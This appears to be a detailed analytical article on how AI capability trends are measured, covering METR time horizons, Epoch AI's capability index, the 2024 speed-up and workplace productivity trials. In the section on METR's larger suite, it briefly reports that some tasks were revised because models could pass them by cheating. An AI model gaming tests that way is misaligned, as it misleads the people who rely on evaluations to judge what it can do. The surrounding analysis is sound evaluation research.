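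METR also gave some later models more help. Most models ran in the same basic scaffold, but o1 and o1-preview had trouble using tools, so METR gave them different ones. Its engineers spent two to three weeks improving the set-up for o1 and about as long on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models used the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. The extra help probably makes the rise at the end of 2024 look a little steeper than it was.

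### Whose working time?

METR's contractors were skilled but had never seen the tasks before. To find out how much that mattered, Kwa and colleagues had both contractors and the code's maintainers fix some real problems in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times predicted and much lower than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a newcomer, which may take someone who knows the project only minutes.

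The way task length is measured can also change the doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they used the benchmark's own time estimates, which were guesses at how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. With those estimates, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's suite, and o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes, compared with 39 minutes. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's tasks.

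The reason seems to be that the guesses were too low for the easiest problems. METR's contractors tried four problems labeled as taking under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Weaker models can solve only the easy problems, so low guesses there shorten their horizons and make later progress look faster.

Using only successful attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction. On many of the longest tasks, more than half of the human attempts failed. Leaving out the failures makes these tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the measured horizons of the models that can do them. Measured the same way as the models, the contractors had a horizon of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues think this is too low because the pay encouraged people to give up quickly and move on to another task.

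### What a larger suite changed

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the suite with a 228-task version. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could pass them by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

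| Model | Original suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Older models had shorter horizons on the new suite than on the old one, and newer models had longer ones, so measured growth got faster. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. Between March and November 2023, GPT-4's horizon grew by more than half on the old suite but barely grew on the new one. The error ranges are very wide and compatible with both results, so we can't tell from the horizons whether there was any progress in those eight months.

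| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, the change raises estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. This fits Costa's finding that a doubling on the first suite corresponds to more than a doubling on the second. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

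The unchanged 196-day figure is less reassuring than it looks because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fixed the early part of the trend line and left it less room to change. Retesting those models would have meant rebuilding the software that connects them to tools. The new line also fits slightly worse than the old one.

METR moved to different evaluation software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran five models through both, using the old tasks:

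| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores, both higher in Vivaria. Still, GPT-4o's horizon fell by a third without any change to the model or the tasks. On the new tasks, the three models METR ran in both programs had nearly the same horizons in each, and METR concluded that the switch of programs explains only a small share of the revisions. It explains none of the 35% drop for the first GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

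### How much the statistics matter

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program had penalized steep slopes, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making growth look slightly too fast. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would change the results.

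| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | Usually 5–10% either way; 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |
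| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |

The shape of the curve matters because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and real models sometimes fail those. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved.

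METR also tried giving all models the same slope, and this predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than any alternative it tested. That suggests there isn't enough data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

The human times are very noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest ratings are probably that long partly because someone was unusually slow or guessed too high, which would inflate the horizons of models that can do those tasks. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but barely changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR puts limited trust in this method.

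A handful of tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. Excluding the published tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because that removes RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench task at which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the published tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

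Most of these corrections lower the estimates for the newest models and leave those for the models of 2023 and 2024 nearly unchanged, so they would slow the trend only slightly. The estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about 7.7 doublings. Cutting the 12 hours by 40% removes 0.7 of a doubling and lengthens the average doubling time by about a tenth, a smaller effect than changing the tasks had.

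### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and let the data determine the relationship. Using METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 AI systems, they fitted

logit P(success) = α − β · f(log₂ t),

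where α is the ability of the AI system and f is a flexible curve that can rise or stay level but can't fall. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

The curve relating how long a task takes a person to how difficult it is for AI was close to straight, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Within that range, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

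This affects the models of 2023 and 2024 most. On the original suite, every model in the table from GPT-4 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon between 5 and 29 minutes. In that range, a small gain in ability can produce a very large gain in the horizon. For example, a model that passes 49% of two-minute tasks and 46% of half-hour tasks has a horizon of just under two minutes. If its successor passes 4 points more at every length, it reaches 50% at half an hour, a horizon more than 15 times as long. With METR's formula and a slope of 0.6, the same 4 points would lengthen the horizon by only about a fifth.

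On tasks left out of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results better than METR's formula by all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of the six, the new horizon was outside METR's 95% interval. The flat stretch may also help explain why the horizon estimate for GPT-4's November version fell by more than half when METR changed the suite, since changing a few tasks can move the 50% point a long way where the curve is flat.

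The flatness could partly come from how METR timed people. If people spend much of a ten-minute attempt reading instructions, their total time is a poor measure of how hard the rest of the task is.

METR's published horizons still work well as an index of ability, so the trend holds up as a record of progress. When Nguyen and Fithian converted their ability estimates, α, to METR's scale, the two series matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. They matched because METR's straight line can't follow the flat stretch, so each model's horizon depends on how it did on all the tasks. But it would be wrong to take the horizons literally and conclude that GPT-4o could do half of all nine-minute tasks and clearly fewer of the twenty-minute ones.

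### Human time as a measure of difficulty outside software

On METR's own tasks, the logarithm of the time humans take accounts for about four fifths of the variation in average success rates. In 2025 METR checked whether the method also works on nine existing benchmarks, including ones on science questions, mathematics contests and self-driving.

On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times of two to six months. On tests of using a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling only about every 20 months. METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

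These figures are rougher than those for METR's own suite. Many of the benchmarks had no human times, so METR estimated them from what it knew. For the Mock AIME, it divided three hours among the 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR also assumed a slope of 0.6. The areas aren't a random sample, since people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon.

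The method failed in some areas. Models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, perhaps because the questions stayed the same length. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether o1 could do it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found the method usable for a collection of mathematical programming problems. But it treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of people and problems.

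*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) casts the most doubt on using horizons for office work in general. In the study, 41 language models attempted 6,648 text-based tasks taken from the US government's catalogue of occupations. People with experience in each job judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. Overall, 60% of the answers passed.

Mertens and colleagues found that longer tasks were only slightly harder. At a pass rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by 6.6 points, to about 53%. With METR's slope of 0.6, success would fall to 17%. In about half of the job families, they found no significant link between length and success.

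When the slope is that shallow, the 50% horizon is almost arbitrary. By the fitted curves, the models as a group had a horizon of about 100 hours if the work only had to be minimally acceptable, but about two and a half hours if it had to be as good as an average worker's. The doubling time is just as misleading. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. Because success depends so little on task length, this useful but modest gain corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 2.7 months.

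The true slope may be steeper than these results suggest. The judges read the answers but didn't use them, and serious mistakes in long work are easy to miss. The participants also reported the task lengths themselves, and errors in those would make the slope look flatter. Still, the gap between the two slopes is so large that METR's horizons shouldn't be read as the length of office task a model could take over.

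### Running out of long tasks

A suite of tasks has a ceiling, just as a multiple-choice test does. The original METR suite already had few tasks near the time horizons of the best models of 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so a developer that happened to train on similar problems could have raised its model's horizon considerably.

The new suite was adequate for only a few months. In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and stopped giving precise estimates beyond that length. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the tasks, the data give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to half, and the estimate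 depends heavily on the assumed curve and on stray failures at easy tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos Preview.

Extending the suite is hard because someone has to do the tasks. A single human attempt at a 200-hour task would take five weeks of full-time work, and METR normally wants several. A reply in the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that researchers could have AI systems judge how difficult tasks are, after checking those judgements against known human times. It also warns that many of the possible replacements wouldn't produce results in human hours, so nobody may ever find out whether a model's horizon is above 200 hours. Even if METR had tasks that long, their difficulty might not keep rising steadily with human time, as Nguyen and Fithian also note. Another range where difficulty barely rises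 could make the horizon jump after a small improvement, while a range where it rises unusually fast could make progress look stalled.

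## Release dates, trend lines and the speed-up of 2024

Benchmark percentages, capability scores and time horizons each describe one model, so a rate of progress depends on how researchers string the models together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds its series in four ways, to see whether the choice changes the answer:

- The record-setting series has every model that scored higher than all earlier releases. Epoch AI and METR normally use this one.
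- The flagship series has the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- The daily best value gives each day the highest score that any released model had reached by then.
- The interpolated daily value draws a straight line from each record to the next and reads off a value for every day in between.

### When releases bunch together

In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-4 held the record for 50 weeks. Four models then broke it within 16 weeks, from Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. OpenAI's o1-mini followed in September and the full o1 in December. The slope of a straight line fitted to these scores by least squares varies considerably by series.

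| Series, from GPT-4 to o1 | ECI points per year |
|---|---|
| The seven record-setting models | 8.4 |
| The same seven plus Claude 2 | 9.9 |
| Daily best value | 5.8 |
| Interpolated daily value | 8.1 |

Each model counts once in the record-setting series, so the four models of spring 2024 make up more than half the data points, while GPT-4's 50 weeks at the top count as only one. A period without a new record adds nothing to the series until it ends. The series also favours lucky scores, which become more likely as more models come out. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, and their scores differ by less than a point, with intervals that almost coincide, but only o1-mini counts as a record.

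A weak model near the start of a flagship series makes the trend line steeper. Claude 2 would have this effect. It would belong in the series as a main numbered release, but it scored almost 7 points lower than GPT-4 despite being released four months later.

The daily best value includes GPT-4's score 352 times and o1's only once, which is why its slope is so low. It also depends on how often companies release models. If a company's internal models improve by a steady 10 points a year, its best public model will be 5 points behind its internal one on average with yearly releases, and about 0.4 points behind with monthly releases. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise its best public score by nearly 5 points on average, even if research didn't speed up.

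Epoch AI included interpolation because it removes most of that effect. However, interpolation counts gains as publicly available before anyone could use them, and it gives no value for the days after the latest record.

### The gap between finishing a model and releasing it

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the seven months between, OpenAI tested the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and improved both the model and the safeguards around it. Neither date is quite right for placing GPT-4 on a trend line, because the system released in March was somewhat different from the one that finished training in August.

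If every developer always waited seven months to release a model, using completion dates would move the whole trend line seven months earlier without changing its slope. A changing delay would distort the slope. Suppose OpenAI had waited only two months to release o1. The time between finishing GPT-4 and finishing o1 would then be 26 months, compared with 21 months between their releases, and the rate of progress between them would fall from 9.3 to 7.6 points a year. Release dates therefore overstate the pace of progress when delays get shorter and understate it when they get longer. Developers seldom publish completion dates, so researchers can't correct a whole series for this.

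The delay also complicates explanations. A bend in the release record in spring 2024 would reflect work that developers had finished some months earlier.

### Three points a year or nine?

The estimated pace depends even more on the choice of end point than on the choice of series. On the ECI, GPT-4 scores 126.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 and o1 142.7. Progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 3 points a year, but extending the period six months to o1 raises the rate to about 9.

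Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because its score of 130 defines the scale. The last column below combines opposite ends of the intervals, so it is wider than a true 90% range.

| From | To | Time | Gain | Points per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 months | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0 to 7 |
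| GPT-4 | o1 | 21 months | 16.5 | 9.3 | 6 to 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | 6 months | 12.7 | 26 | 22 to 28 |

Because GPT-4's score is uncertain, the data are consistent with anything from no progress to 7 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the speed-up in the second half of 2024 was real, and GPT-4's score can't explain it, since the last row doesn't use that score.

The rate of 26 points a year, though, is based on only two models released six months apart, and the later one, o1, was the first full model of a new type, so the rate does not establish a trend. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, the record rose by about 13 points a year.

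The intervals depend on the statistical method used. GPT-4's interval was 18 points wide in Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025 and 9 points wide by September 2026. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI's Bayesian fit makes the intervals better justified.

### Looking for the bend

Lines between pairs of models waste most of the data. Epoch AI instead fitted two connected line segments to all 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and November 2025:

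ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ).

Here t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint, the date at which the line changes slope. Before the breakpoint, the index rises by b points a year, and after it by b + c points a year. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. It then repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data to see how much the results varied.

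| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the breakpoint | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after it | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The speed-up is fairly well established, but its date is uncertain. The interval for the breakpoint covers 17 months and still ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. The formula probably explains part of the early date, because its two segments have to meet and so the line can't jump. If scores did jump in September, the line would have to steepen beforehand to reach the higher scores.

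A problem with one release date has a smaller effect. This dataset lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 and dates it to May 2024, but the newer dataset lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The higher score seems to belong to the September version, when o1-mini had already scored higher. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini as the record, the best breakpoint moves to mid-May and the slopes become about 8 and 16.

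The figure of 8 points a year before the break is more doubtful. Four of the 17 models came out within 14 weeks in the winter of 2021–22, when the record rose from Gopher's 104.0 to GPT-3.5's 118.6. Over the next two years, up to Claude 3 Opus, it rose by only 8 points in total. The straight line averages these two slow years with a sudden rise that is based on very uncertain scores.

Ho and colleagues also found a breakpoint in April 2024, with the pace rising from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year (roughly 8 to 16 ECI points). With the older models included, they found a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024. Both analyses draw on Epoch AI's collection of scores, so this isn't independent confirmation.

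METR's time horizons are a better check because they come from a separate set of tasks. Epoch AI found that their growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, sped up by 40% in October 2024. That would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. METR had already suggested a faster pace for 2024, but that first estimate was based on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024, but their dates for the change differ by six months and their estimates of its size differ by a factor of two.

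### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch AI's later analysis, from September 2026, drops the requirement that the segments meet. It fits one line to ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The lines rise by 6 and 14 points a year, respectively.

On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other line was at 132.6. That is a jump of nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace, and growth afterwards was more than twice as fast.

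Models without reasoning training also sped up, so reasoning training doesn't explain all of the speed-up. These models gained 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 11 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which came out eight months later. A single trend line at 6 points a year runs below the scores at both ends and above them in the middle.

There are at least two possible reasons. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of its time that the following year was bound to look slow. Or developers may have begun to change their methods before any of them released a reasoning model. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that the split isn't clear-cut, because several changes came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning in the last stages of training and let models use more computing power for each answer. Scores by release date can't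 separate these causes.

### Four metrics and eight curves

A curve with more adjustable numbers can always fit past data at least as well. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted models that they hadn't yet seen. It used four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the newer task suite
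- a mathematics index, which combines answers to individual questions from MATH, FrontierMath, the Mock AIME and other contests
- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks

To each metric it fitted eight curves, where t is the time in years since the first model.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays the same |
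| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | Can jump and change once |
| Broken line | Straight, or with one change of slope | Changes at a date taken from the data, if at all |
| Logarithmic | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
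| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the earliest models and compared its predictions with later models. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit stopped at June 2024, before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. To see how close the results were, it also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve predicted best.

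Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best, with a jump and then growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The conclusion held for all four ways of building a series. But on any single metric, several of the accelerating curves also fit well, so Epoch AI didn't settle on a precise rate of growth.

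The count of three out of four makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is. The metrics overlap, since FrontierMath and the Mock AIME count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index, and all the metrics score many of the same models. The reasoning split also had an advantage over the other curves, because Epoch AI decided to try it in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. The test on later data therefore wasn't blind.

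WeirdML was the exception, as a straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their training on that kind of work. This result is only weak evidence that the speed-up disappears wherever developers aren't aiming for it, because the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, and a moderate change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed.

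### Why mathematics and code may run ahead

Reinforcement learning requires telling good answers from bad ones millions of times. A program can do this with little effort for mathematics, by comparing each answer with the correct one, and for code, by running tests, but nobody can check a legal strategy or a management decision that way. Developers have therefore applied the new training most heavily to mathematics and programming, and the three metrics that sped up consist largely of those two subjects. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it found may not extend to work that is harder to check.

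If progress became twice as fast on half the tasks in an index and didn't change on the other half, the index would rise about one and a half times as fast, and most readers would take that for a general speed-up. An index made up mainly of the tasks that sped up would rise almost twice as fast.

A single model's scores can differ between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, 164 in software engineering and 166 overall. At 14 points a year, the gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress. A program can check the answers in both subjects, and the index is far less informative about subjects where that isn't possible.

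### How often would the method raise a false alarm?

Ho and colleagues tested their breakpoint method on simulated data, where they knew the true pace. In a typical run, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added random noise to its capability. In some runs, the models' capabilities began to grow faster at a certain date while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. The program estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, found the best breakpoint and compared the slopes on either side. It reported a speed-up if the ratio of the slopes passed a set threshold.

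With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of pace within two or three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did, but the size of the speed-up made little difference.

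But when the true pace never changed, the program still reported a speed-up in 38% of runs on average, and in between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. A program that can put the breakpoint anywhere will often find a date after which the scores rise faster by chance.

Even if the method caught every real doubling, with a false-alarm rate of 38%, someone who had thought a doubling as likely as no change should be only about 72% confident of one after an alarm. On the real data, the speed-up was 1.95 times, just below the team's threshold of 2, so there was no alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible changes for closer study.

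The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 goes beyond that alarm. Results on METR's separate tasks also show a speed-up that year, and a known change in training methods could have caused it. A bend in the trend at an arbitrary date, with no explanation, would be much less credible.

### A smooth curve, a break or a jump

The speed-up could have taken three forms, each with different implications for future progress. Progress may have been accelerating gradually all along, it may have switched to a faster steady pace, or it may have leapt once and then returned to its old pace.

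The 17 records in Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis aren't enough to settle the question of the 2024 speed-up. Epoch AI compared a single straight line with two connected segments using the AIC, a measure of model fit on which lower is better, and left smooth curves for later. The same formula also gives AIC values for two other curves fitted to the same records.

| Curve | AIC |
|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 |
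| Quadratic | 46.1 |
| Two connected segments, break in April 2024 | 43.6 |
| Two separate lines, split at 12 September 2024 | 43.0 |

The straight line does worst on this measure. The connected segments beat it in about 90% of 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and in about 80% on a stricter measure that penalizes each extra parameter more heavily. But the quadratic is only 2.5 points behind the connected segments, and the two models with a break are practically tied. The split date in the last row comes from the release of o1-preview and o1-mini rather than from the scores. Counting it as another adjustable parameter would put that row at 45.0.

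The newer data help more, because smoothly accelerating progress should have made reasoning models improve faster in 2026 than in 2025. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The pace therefore looks steady, at least up to June 2026.

A leap followed by a return to the old pace fits the index even less well. If the record had grown at the old 6 points a year from its higher level of September 2024, it would have been around 148 in June 2026, but it was 162.5. Nobody could have known this at the end of 2024, when the reasoning line was about 7 points above the other line and the initial jump made up more than two thirds of that gap. By June 2026, the jump made up only about a quarter of the gap.

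A jump together with a steeper slope best describes the ECI. Other measures are more compatible with a temporary boost. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter notes that METR's 80% horizons seem to stagnate after GPT-4, rise sharply with reasoning models and return to their earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizons show no such clear slowdown. These trends are read off a chart by eye, from a handful of models, but they fit the guess in the post that the fast pace would last only while developers could cheaply expand reinforcement learning from a small base.

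*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) formalizes that idea by modeling capability as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning. It shows that this product can look much like METR's exponential trend. On this view, a long smooth curve may consist of several separate advances, and growth stops being exponential if no new one arrives. The paper predicted that reasoning would level off in the near future. The ECI shows no sign of this up to June 2026, although a plateau would be hard to see in its first few months.

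The same difficulties arose with later models. Anthropic tracks its own models on a version of the ECI that includes internal tests, and in spring 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's trend. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, putting the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 makes the pace rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives speed-ups of up to 4.3 times for other breakpoints. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview, according to a comment on the same analysis. Opus 4.7 didn't set a record, so a series limited to record-setting models would exclude it and still show the steeper slope.

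METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence, most of which Anthropic didn't allow METR to publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports its main estimate, that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Globaia reports that METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR counted newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

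## Whether rising scores meant more useful work

The speed-up of 2024 was in test scores, and usefulness does not always rise at the same rate as scores. It can rise faster, more slowly or in steps. Suppose a job has ten parts, all of which must be right, and a model gets each part right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it finishes the whole job correctly 11% of the time. A model that gets 90% of the parts right finishes 35% of the jobs, and one that gets 99% right finishes 90%. From the weakest of these models to the strongest, the score on a benchmark of single parts would rise by 19 points, while the share of jobs finished correctly would grow eightfold. A company that needed 95% of jobs finished correctly would still not use any of the three models.

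A test's construct validity is how well it measures the ability it is named for, such as legal skill. The score is only a stand-in for that ability. Costa lists three checks: different tests of the same ability should agree, tests of different abilities should agree less, and the score should predict some outcome outside the test. The correlations between benchmarks behind the ECI are evidence on the first two checks, but usefulness depends on the third. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a large review that found weaknesses in nearly every benchmark it examined, either in how the benchmark defined the ability or in how well its tasks represented it.

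### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and put this at about the 90th percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced the percentile to a comparison with people who sat the exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and they tend to score well below the usual candidates. He also recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

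| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | – |
| July candidates | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were graded, so even the lower essay percentiles may be too high.

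Percentiles are also a poor measure of pace. Human scores cluster in the middle, so the same gain in marks moves a model past far more people there than at either end. GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth, and the gain from there to GPT-4 spanned that middle range.

Even with the percentile corrected, the bar exam may not be a valid test of a model's legal skill. It works for people because someone who can pass it can usually also interview a client or notice that a document is missing. Nobody had shown that the same holds for language models. GPT-4 did worst on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's actual work.

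### Trials with people at work

Field trials avoid this problem by measuring the work itself. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

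How much AI helped programmers depended heavily on the task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelancers to write a simple web server from scratch. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues later studied the same product among 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

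By contrast, METR's randomised trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed developers down. Its 16 participants were experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the best models at the time could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues without help.

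These trials don't show that AI became less useful between Copilot and 2025, because the people and the work were different. A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Let T be the time someone needs to do a task alone, p the chance that the AI's output is usable, and c the time spent instructing the AI and checking its output. If the person does the task alone whenever the AI fails, the average time saved is

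pT − c.

With c at 20 minutes, the savings would be:

| Chance of usable output | Newcomer, T = 60 minutes | Expert, T = 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −8 minutes | −14 minutes |
| 50% | +10 minutes | −5 minutes |
| 80% | +28 minutes | +4 minutes |

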